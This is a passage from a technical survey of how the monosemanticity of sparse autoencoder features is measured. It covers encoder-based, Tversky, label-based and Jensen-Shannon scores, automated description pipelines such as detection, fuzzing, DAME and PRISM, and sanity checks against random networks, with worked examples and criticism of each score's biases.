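Much of this is a shift in the baseline. If we subtract the score of the original coordinates, which is roughly that of random images, and divide by the difference between 1 and that score, the SAE's averages become 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. This suggests that the SAE's improvement over chance is similar with either encoder. The human study supports this, since CLIP's scores matched people's choices about as often as DINOv2's did.

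Comparing scores computed with the same encoder is therefore more trustworthy than comparing raw values from different papers. For example, *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses the score with MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP, to compare ways of training SAEs on images and text. It reports higher scores for its own method with both kinds of input. That comparison is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to compare its scores with those that Pach and colleagues got with DINOv2.

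Even after a baseline correction, the score depends on which inputs the encoder places close together. If it places wolves close to huskies but far from poodles, a unit for "wolf or husky" will score higher than a unit for "dog". These groupings may not match the distinctions that matter in the model under study.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński remove the outside encoder. Their score describes each image by the set of SAE units that are active on it. A unit counts as active if its activation is above its own average on the training data. For two images with active sets $B_n$ and $B_m$, the similarity is

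$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features. Filus and Pokuciński set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the similarity is the number of units active on both images divided by the number active on either. A unit's score is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the unit is active. A unit that is never active scores 0.

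Suppose the two dogs and the car from the earlier example also activate other units besides the one we are scoring. The first dog activates units for fur, ears and grass, the second activates fur, ears and ball, and the car activates wheels and road. The dogs share three of the five units they activate between them, so their similarity is 0.6. The car shares only the scored unit with each dog, one of six, so its similarity to each is 0.17. The average over the three pairs is 0.31. If the threshold were above 0.5, the car would not count and the score would be 0.6. How strongly the unit is active affects the score only by determining whether an input passes the threshold.

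The idea is that images of a single concept tend to share a context. A unit for bird wings will often be active together with units for beaks and feathers. This is plausible for many objects but less so for concepts that occur in many contexts. A unit for the colour red may be active on fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, which activate few other units in common, so it would score badly despite having one meaning. A unit could also score well while responding to two unrelated things, if they usually appear in the same photographs.

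The score also depends on the rest of the dictionary. In a Top-k SAE, each image has at most $k$ active units, and any two images that activate the same unit share at least that one. Their similarity therefore can't be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.053 for $k = 10$ and 0.008 for $k = 64$. Filus and Pokuciński found that their Top-k SAEs with $k = 10$ scored much higher than those with larger $k$, and the higher minimum accounts for at least a little of that difference.

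The Tversky score was tested on 54 SAEs, 18 for each of the three image models, using Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. On DINOv3, where the encoder problem is smallest, its correlation with the MonoSemanticity score across units was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. On CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In some cases where the two scores disagreed, the Tversky score was more accurate. For example, one unit that was active on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3 but a Tversky score of 0.05.

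They also tested whether SAEs with higher average scores make it easier to delete a concept. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the image classes from the SAE's activations, set the units that mattered most for one class to zero, and measured the fall in accuracy on that class. With four units set to zero, the fall on CLIP correlated at 0.86 with the Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score, but the MonoSemanticity score was the better predictor on DINOv3 and BLIP2. With 32 units set to zero, neither score predicted the fall on CLIP.

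This supports the claim that anisotropy hurts the older score, but it is weaker evidence that either score measures meaning. Each correlation was computed from 18 SAEs that differ in sparsity and width. The sparser ones often had both higher Tversky scores and larger drops in accuracy, so sparsity alone could produce much of the correlation. Deleting units also changed only the classifier's input, so it did not test whether CLIP itself uses them.

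Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the images' vectors vary within a unit's active set, to guard against units that are active together for no good reason. This seems sensible, but the vectors come from the model under study, so the check again depends on a network's geometry.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

For text, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use examples that people have labelled by whether they contain a concept, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score combines three quantities to measure how well a single unit captures the concept and how close it is to being the only unit that does.

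*Capacity*, $A_0$, is the accuracy with which the best single unit separates two groups of examples. A decision tree, which classifies examples by a series of yes-or-no threshold tests, selects the unit and threshold that best separate the groups. Chance accuracy is 0.5 when the groups are the same size.

*Local disentanglement* measures how much accuracy falls when the best unit is no longer available. If the next-best unit has accuracy $A_1$, then

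$$L = 2\,(A_0 - A_1)$$

*Global disentanglement* measures how little accuracy improves when the tree may use more units. If $C_i$ is the accuracy at the $i$th step of adding units, and the tree needs $n$ steps to become almost perfect, then

$$G = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - A_0)$$

The score for one concept is $A_0 \times (L + G)/2$, and the overall score is the average over concepts. In an example from the paper, an SAE trained on Llama 3 has $A_0 = 0.75$, $L = 0.10$ and $G = 0.79$. These rounded values give 0.33, and Härle and colleagues report 0.34.

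An SAE in which no unit carries any information about the concept still scores 0.25. In that case $A_0 = 0.5$ and $L = 0$, and $G = 1$ because adding more units doesn't help. Ordinary SAEs averaged only 0.27 in the paper's main experiments, even though their best units had an average accuracy of 0.70, so the three components are much easier to interpret than the combined score.

The score is also lower when units are duplicated. If an SAE has two identical units that both detect toxicity perfectly, then $A_0 = 1$, $L = 0$ and $G = 1$, and the score is 0.5, although most people would say that both units are monosemantic. Härle and colleagues intend the lower score, because they count a feature as monosemantic only if no other feature represents its concept similarly well. This criterion is useful for someone who wants to switch a concept off by changing one unit, but being the only unit that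 represents a concept well is a different property from having one meaning.

The opposite error is more serious. A unit that is active on both toxic comments and Korean recipes could score 1 if the test data contained no recipes.

Härle and colleagues also trained a *guided* SAE using the same labels. Its training loss includes the usual reconstruction error and a penalty when a chosen unit is inactive while its concept is present, or active while it is absent. On toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, the guided SAE scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed 41 units on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single best unit.

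This improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewarded nearly the same thing that the score measures. Steering is a more independent test. Härle and colleagues used the units' directions to change what Llama wrote, then combined a classifier's rating of the target concept with a language model's rating of the text's quality. Compared with the ordinary SAE, the guided one raised this combined measure from 0.95 to 0.98 for reducing toxicity and from 0.64 to 0.72 for Shakespearean style. Training on labels therefore improved steering somewhat, but by much less than it improved the score, which nearly doubled.

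### The Jensen-Shannon separability score

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also used labels but compared several concepts at once. They first found the 80 most active features for each concept and calculated the share that appeared in every list. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38% in the language model Gemma-2-2B and 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 units. They considered this measure too crude, because a neuron that is active for two concepts may be active at different strengths for each.

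Their *concept separability score* uses the whole distribution of a feature's activations. For each of $k$ concepts, they make a histogram $P_i$ of the activations on examples of that concept. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy $H$ (a measure of spread, in bits) of the combined histogram minus the average entropy of the separate ones:

$$\text{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} P_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(P_i), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}$$

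$D$ is 0 if the feature behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if the histograms don't overlap. A layer's score is the average of $D$ over its features.

Suppose a neuron has only two activation levels, high and low, and is tested on news articles on four topics. If it is high on sport and low on the other three, the combined histogram is 25% high and 75% low. Its entropy is 0.81 bits, so $D = \sqrt{0.81/2} = 0.64$. If the neuron is high on both sport and business, the entropy is 1 bit and $D$ is 0.71. A neuron that is high on two topics therefore scores higher than one that is high on a single topic. A neuron would need a different level for each of the four topics to score 1.

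This happens because the formula measures how much a feature's activation reveals about which topic is present, and a feature with several distinguishable meanings can reveal a lot. Fereidouni and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that a neuron with clearly separate activation ranges may still count as monosemantic, although it would fail the splitting criterion.

Fereidouni and colleagues also use a rule that has the opposite effect, setting $D$ to 1 if all of a feature's activations come from a single concept. A perfect detector of sport gets this maximum score, but so does a unit that is active on just one sports article in the whole dataset. SAEs contain many rarely active units, so the rule probably favours SAEs over the original model. Small samples have a similar effect, because two histograms with only a few activations each may fail to overlap by chance.

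With this caveat, the SAEs scored higher than the original model on all five datasets. On news topics, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.37, while an SAE with about 16,000 units scored 0.65 and one with about 65,000 units scored 0.71. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of emotions, where the scores were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. As in the work of Pach and colleagues, the original model's "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so MLP neurons might score higher.

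The best support for the score comes from *concept erasure*, which means suppressing features so that a model stops recognising one concept but still recognises the others. Across both models studied (the other was DeepSeek-R1), the separability score had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively partial suppression worked. Some correlation is expected, because one of the suppression methods uses the same histograms to decide how much to reduce each activation and should therefore work better when the histograms overlap less. But the correlation was still 0.66 for a cruder method that sets the most active features to zero without using histograms. These tests intervened on the model and measured its answers, so they come closer to testing causal role than measuring the similarity of a unit's images does. However, the correlation is between averages over whole layers, so it doesn't show that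 a feature with a high score will be a good one to suppress.

### Training on the score

Training an SAE directly to get a high MonoSemanticity score would take a lot of computation if the score were calculated pair by pair. With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs, and the calculation would have to be repeated at every training step. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute exactly the same score without comparing any pairs.

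Let $h_n$ be the encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, so that $h_n \cdot h_m = s_{nm}$. Add up these vectors, each multiplied by its rescaled activation, and square the length of the sum:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_n \tilde a_n^2 + 2\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}$$

The last term is twice the numerator of the score. Squaring the plain sum of activations gives twice the denominator in the same way. The computer therefore needs only three running totals for each unit, $u = \sum \tilde a_n$, $v = \sum \tilde a_n^2$ and $w = \sum \tilde a_n h_n$, and the score is

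$$\text{MS} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v}$$

For the dogs and the car, $u = 2.5$, $v = 2.25$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 4.65$, so the score is $2.4/4 = 0.6$, as before. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of images instead of its square. For 65,536 images, the time fell from 1,516 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

MonoLoss is 1 minus the average score of the active units in a batch of training images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the usual SAE objective, which made training about 4% slower in one test. They compared SAEs trained with and without it, using four SAE designs, three image models and two datasets. The average score rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For one SAE design on CLIP, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while variance explained fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.65, was on an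 image classifier trained with labels, where variance explained fell from 78.7% to 76.3%.

A higher score could mean only that the SAE learned the encoder's quirks, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured *class purity*, the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the unit's most common ImageNet class. People assigned these classes, so purity does not depend on the encoder. Training with MonoLoss raised purity in all 12 combinations of SAE design and image model. On the labelled classifier, it rose from 0.15 to 0.72 for one design, and on CLIP from 0.14 to 0.46. For SAEs with a standard ReLU, it stayed below 0.08.

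This is evidence that the method made the inputs more coherent by a standard other than its own, but not that it produced better detectors, because a unit can become purer by being active on fewer images. A unit active on a single image has a purity of 1. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an image classifier with MonoLoss on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared two units of the same rank. The unit from the model without MonoLoss was active on 2,837 images of many kinds, while the unit from the model with MonoLoss was active on 73, all apparently of horses. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 horses in its test set alone, so this very pure unit misses more than nine in ten of them.

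The average purity also leaves out units that are never active, so it can rise because low-purity units stop activating. With SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, nearly 40% of the units fell to a score of zero at the strongest setting. The loss of inactive units can't explain the largest gain in purity, though, since almost all of the units trained on the labelled classifier kept a positive score.

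Accuracy on ordinary image classification is measured independently of both the score and purity, but it improved little. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with MonoLoss raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.34% to 80.93% at the best of four settings and lowered it slightly at the other three. The largest gain on any dataset was about 0.6 percentage points. Applying MonoLoss directly to the model's last layer made the model overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. The researchers avoided this by adding an extra layer and applying the loss there.

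Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the encoder's quality and suggest combining several encoders. That would make it harder for training to raise the score through one encoder's errors, but units could still become too narrow. Measuring what fraction of horses a "horse" unit detects would address that problem more directly.

The table compares the four scores, using the criteria of meaning from the workshop paper. None of the scores measures whether a feature has a single causal role.

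| Score | Data needed | Criterion served | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score, from Pach and colleagues | Unlabelled images and an outside encoder | Coherent inputs | Rises with an encoder that makes all images similar; penalises dense activations; unreliable for units active on very few images |
| Tversky score, from Filus and Pokuciński | Unlabelled inputs and the SAE's own activations | Coherent inputs, judged by shared context | Favours sparser SAEs and concepts with a consistent context; depends on the other units |
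| Feature Monosemanticity Score, from Härle and colleagues | Examples labelled for each concept | Reliable detection by one unit alone | Gives 0.25 when no unit is informative; penalises duplicates; misses meanings outside the dataset |
| Jensen-Shannon separability score, from Fereidouni and colleagues | Examples labelled with several concepts | Detection, as separation between concepts | Can favour several distinguishable meanings over one; gives rarely active units the maximum |

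## Scores computed from a written description of a feature

Automated interpretability scores test a written description of a feature, such as "plural nouns", whereas a researcher can compute any of the four scores above without learning what the feature means. Automated scoring has become the standard way to assess features in language models, where an SAE can have millions of units.

### The automated pipeline

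A researcher runs the model on a large body of text and records when each feature is active. A language model, the *explainer*, then reads some of the texts that activate a feature, usually with the active tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. The *scorer*, which can be the same language model with a different prompt, receives the description and new texts and predicts the feature's activations on them. The score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations.

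The 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started established this method, with a version now called *simulation* scoring. For each neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, for every token in other excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

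Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 4 on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are old", and 0 on the other six words. A scorer that predicts 10 for "keys" and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it also predicts 10 for "cabinet", the correlation falls to 0.65.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed simpler tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argued that SAE units are inactive so much of the time that telling active from inactive matters more than predicting the exact strength. In *detection*, the scorer receives whole texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the active tokens.

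Fuzzing and detection scores can differ. Suppose a feature is active on "keys" only when the word is the subject of a sentence. The description "the word keys" would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in every text that activates the feature. It would score worse on detection if the test included sentences like "She lost the keys", where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

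The table shows their cost estimates for scoring with Llama 70B on 100 texts per feature, and how well each score agreed with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on each token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
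| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

People rated how well a description fitted a given text, so their ratings don't show whether the description also fits many texts on which the feature is inactive.

A low score doesn't show that a feature lacks a clear meaning, because all three tests are based only on inputs. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. For features like this they proposed *intervention scoring*. The researcher activates the feature artificially while the model writes, then measures how much the resulting text raises the probability that the scorer assigns to the description. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. Comparisons need interventions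 of equal strength, since a very strong one can force the same output every time, which is easy to describe.

### Current practice

Detection and fuzzing are now common, and simulation is still in use, for example in the neuron tests by Tigges and colleagues. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. Its main finding is that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores, so comparing scores from two papers is risky unless their pipelines match. Even with a shared pipeline, the scores may not separate SAE designs very well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs that uses a form of detection, rarely shows significant differences between designs.

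The scorer may also answer correctly without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in the structure of detection and fuzzing tests, such as the number of marked tokens, that can reveal the answer. It did not find that these shortcuts changed which descriptions ranked highest, but it tested this with only one scorer and 49 features from one SAE. It warns against treating the result as proof that the shortcuts are harmless.

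Some recent work omits the prediction step. For its interpretability score, *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 features that passed filters and gives GPT-4o the texts that activate each one most. GPT-4o returns a description and a score together, without predicting activations on new text. The paper checks these ratings against human annotators, but people can agree that a set of examples looks coherent without knowing whether the description would predict activations on other texts.

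### Base rates

Detection tests often contain far more active texts than a random sample would. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, used 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each feature in their main comparisons. In ordinary text, a feature might be active on only one token in 10,000, which greatly changes what a good score means.

Suppose a description flags 90% of the tokens on which the feature is active (its sensitivity) and leaves out 90% of the others (its specificity). Its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.9. Suppose also that the feature is active on 100 of every million tokens of ordinary text. In a million tokens, the description flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 10% of the other 999,900, which is 99,990 tokens. The feature is active on only 90 of the 100,080 flagged tokens, or about 0.09%.

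A flagged token is still nine times as likely as an average token to activate the feature, so the description is somewhat informative, but it would be a poor statement of what the feature means. The problem is smaller for whole texts, because a text has more chances to contain an active token. If active tokens rarely occur together, about one 32-token text in 300 contains one, and about 3% of the flagged texts would contain one.

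A perfect result on the inactive examples wouldn't show that the description's flags are reliable in ordinary text either. If a description wrongly flags 0.5% of inactive tokens, a test with 100 inactive examples will show no errors about 60% of the time. But with the same 90% sensitivity, the feature would be active on fewer than 2% of the tokens the description flags in ordinary text.

Testing a description on randomly sampled tokens creates a different problem, because an incomplete description can get a perfect score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample will probably contain neither. If so, the feature is inactive on every token in the sample, and a description that mentions only Socrates predicts this with perfect accuracy.

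The choice of measure can also hide errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests what happens when a description misses half of the true cases. Plain accuracy falls by 0.25 for a feature that is active about half the time, but by less than 0.0001 for one that is active on one input in 10,000. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, falls by 0.25 in both cases. But if a description of the rare feature instead flags one false case for every true one, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.00005, even though half of the flagged cases are wrong.

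This raises the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Researchers at OpenAI raised a similar objection to simulation scores in 2024. They pointed out that the description "stop" would score well even for a feature that is active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

Setting separate requirements for the two kinds of error can reduce the problem. *From Input to Output* (2026), which uses an AI agent to describe SAE units, measures "activation coverage" and "boundary rejection" (roughly, whether the description covers what activates the feature and excludes what doesn't). It reports their harmonic mean but accepts a description only if both scores are at least 0.8. A description that scored 1.0 on one and 0.7 on the other would fail, even though its harmonic mean would be 0.82. The test is more demanding when the texts to be excluded closely resemble those that activate the feature.

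### Strong and weak activations

A test also has to include the right active texts. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four SAE features, from 0 for a description irrelevant to the text to 3 for one that cleanly identified what had activated the feature. They called the result *specificity*, which here means how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, a different sense from the one above.

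For all four features, the strongest activations fitted the descriptions very well, but the fit got worse as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active almost only on references to the bridge, and weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so typical features may well fit their descriptions less closely.

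They suggest several explanations for weak activations. The model could be less confident that the concept is present, or the text could be a less central example of it. Either would be compatible with the feature having one meaning. A weak activation could also come from interference between features or from an SAE that separates them imperfectly. Or the description could be slightly wrong, and the feature might still have one meaning that nobody has identified yet.

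Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable if we compare one strong activation with one weak one, but there may be many more weak ones. Suppose a description fits 95% of the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and 40% of the rest. It would score 95% if tested on the strongest tenth, but 45.5% if tested on all of them.

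The examples shown to the explainer matter for the same reason. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from only the strongest activations with descriptions written from the whole range, and tested both on examples from every tenth of the range. The descriptions written from the strongest activations were better at excluding inactive texts but missed more of the weak activations, while the others were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest activations, as many do, would not have detected the missed weak activations.

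Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure *sensitivity*, by which they mean how reliably a feature is active on text that fits its description. As a basic check, they showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. A high rating on their 0-to-3 scale does not show that a feature is sensitive, which is an important gap because sensitivity was 0.09% in the base-rate example.

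According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), most earlier tests used the written description to find or generate suitable texts. A poor result could mean that the feature is unreliable or that the description is wrong. The paper instead measures sensitivity without a description, so a wrong description cannot cause a poor result.

### DAME: ranking examples by strength

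*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) presents Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), a test that covers more of the activation range and also checks whether the most heavily used features do worse than others. A feature's *dominance* on an input is its share of the SAE's total activation. If three units are active with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DAME averages each feature's dominance over many inputs, divides the features into four equal groups by average dominance, and tests 20 features from each group.

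For each feature, a language model writes a description from the 20 texts that activate it most, without seeing the activation values. DAME sorts the remaining texts into groups with high, middle and low activation. In each question, a judge model gets one text from each group and uses the description to rank the three by how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of questions ranked perfectly. Random guessing would score about 17%.

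Every question includes all three levels, so a rare feature gets the same kind of test as a common one. DAME therefore avoids the Socrates problem, but it doesn't estimate how many false positives a description would produce in ordinary text.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant features scored lower in about 65% of the SAEs. This is worrying because someone who uses an SAE to explain a model's output will encounter these features most often. But the average difference is small, and the dominant features scored higher in two of the seven groups of SAEs tested. On six SAEs, the deficit ranged from about 3 to 19 percentage points depending on which language models wrote and judged the descriptions, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

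In two SAEs selected because they had a deficit, DAME found gaps of about 12 and 10 points, while a test of only whether the feature was active found almost none. DAME may be detecting a real problem that the simpler test misses. However, it also requires a description to predict how strongly a feature activates, which is different from what the feature means. A feature for days of the week could have a single meaning but be more active on "Tuesday" than on "Friday" for reasons a short description wouldn't mention. If the low-activation text contained no day, the judge would put it last but have to guess the order of the other two, and the feature would score about 50%.

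DAME takes a lot of computation, so researchers often judge an SAE during training by how sparse it is, how many units are never or almost never active, and how large its reconstruction error is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* combined these three measures into one ranking. The combined ranking had a rank correlation with DAME scores of 0.71 for the most dominant features but only 0.36 for all features. Only one or two of the SAEs in its top ten were also in DAME's top ten.

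Even the correlation of 0.71 may exaggerate how useful the composite is for choosing between SAEs trained on the same model. The comparison included SAEs trained on different models, and the SAEs' average reconstruction errors ranged from 0.0003 to 146, partly because the models' activations differ. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect differences between models.

### PRISM: several descriptions for one feature

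A description can predict activations well by listing unrelated things, such as cats and cars for the Inception v1 neuron that responds to both. DAME sets a limit of 15 words per description, but the explainer often exceeds it, and a list of two concepts would fit within it anyway.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions and measures how similar they are. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, turns each into a vector with a separate language model, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the texts in each cluster have in common. The *polysemanticity score* is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions. Despite the name, a high score means the feature looks monosemantic.

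PRISM can reverse a conclusion based on a single description. In its 2023 project, OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of the neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles, which have little in common. But PRISM describes only inputs, so it would probably also score the "John" neuron as polysemantic, even though that neuron's output has a single meaning.

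The score depends on how the clusters are divided among a feature's meanings. Suppose a feature has two meanings, and two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 if they concern the same meaning and 0.3 otherwise. If three clusters cover one meaning and two cover the other, the average over the ten pairs of descriptions is 0.54. If the split is four to one, the average is 0.66, although the feature still has two meanings. Like the MonoSemanticity score, this score also depends on how an outside network measures similarity.

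The paper reports that PRISM's scores agreed closely with human ratings, but the ratings came from one co-author who looked at six features.

To test whether the descriptions were accurate, the researchers had Gemini write texts to fit each one and checked whether these activated the feature more than random texts did. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's older method, which gives each neuron a single description. Much of this advantage comes from choosing the best of five, since the best of five descriptions assigned to neurons at random still averaged 0.65. PRISM's best descriptions scored well above that, so they clearly contain real information. But the average over all five PRISM descriptions was also 0.65, so a typical one is about as accurate as a description from OpenAI's method.

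This accuracy also depends on strong activations. When PRISM used texts from the lowest quarter of the activation range, the best of five averaged 0.69, close to the result for randomly assigned descriptions.

A feature's descriptions can be similar to each other and still be wrong, so similarity and accuracy need separate tests. Of all the features in the study, units in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 had the descriptions most similar to each other, so they received PRISM's highest monosemanticity scores. But the best of their five descriptions had an average AUC of only 0.54, and the average over all five was 0.43, worse than guessing. The AUC may understate the accuracy of descriptions of SAE units, because the test averages activations over a whole text, and a unit that responds strongly to one word in a long passage will have a low average.

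## Testing feature scores against random models and known answers

A feature score can be high for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned, so researchers also test the scores themselves. They can compute a score on a *null model*, a comparison case with no learned features, or on artificial data whose true features they know. They can also check whether features with higher scores work better in practice, for example when steering a model's output.

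### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
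- a copy whose weights are all Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and the final stream into logits;
- a control that keeps all the trained weights but gives every token a new random vector each time it occurs.

The random networks can't predict text, so their SAEs have no learned computation to find. In the control, the activations also don't show which words are in the input.

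For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 units, used a Llama model to describe them, and computed fuzzing scores as an AUC. The control scored close to chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and in the largest Pythia model the results for trained and random networks overlapped. SAEs for trained and random networks often had similar reconstruction quality too. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

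One measure, *token entropy*, did separate trained models from random ones. For each unit, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples and computed the entropy of those totals. A unit active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four different words has 2 bits. Token entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random networks. A typical unit from layer 20 of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

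The control also had units with high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't set the trained model apart. The trained model differed in that some of its units had both high entropy and a good fuzzing score, which means that one description covered each unit's activations on many different words. But a unit for "the", "a" and "an" would have fairly high entropy without representing anything very abstract.

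### Real structure in random networks

There is a good reply to this result, which Heap and colleagues discuss themselves. A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of feature values, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

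The feature values $z$ are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may therefore be able to recover them. On this view the "Stark" unit is a correct finding about the activations. (The explainer's description of it was "nouns representing individuals or entities" with authority over something, so even a very simple unit can get a bad description.)

This argument covers only the matrix multiplications, but toy experiments suggest that something similar happens with a nonlinear function. When the researchers passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could rebuild the outputs with fewer active units than they needed for the inputs. But the same was true of Gaussian noise, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's architecture rather than the text.

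The reply successfully defends the claim that a good score reflects a real pattern in when a unit is active. But it doesn't show that a unit with a good score reflects a learned computation or plays a causal role in the model's behaviour, which is usually what researchers study the unit to find out.

The problem is probably worst for features that follow particular words. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that many concepts in text appear as sparse patterns in the input, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not. In a language model, a feature that tracks the subject of a sentence would be better evidence of learning than one that tracks the word "keys".

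### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** each unit stands for a random direction that training can't change, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine which inputs a unit responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
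- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction starts out random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 units, of which about 160 are active on each token. The table compares an ordinary SAE with the best baseline on each measure.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best baseline | Which baseline |
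|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen Decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |

The interpretability score is accuracy on a balanced detection test. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier recognises a concept from the single most informative unit. The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies unit activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The RAVEL score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

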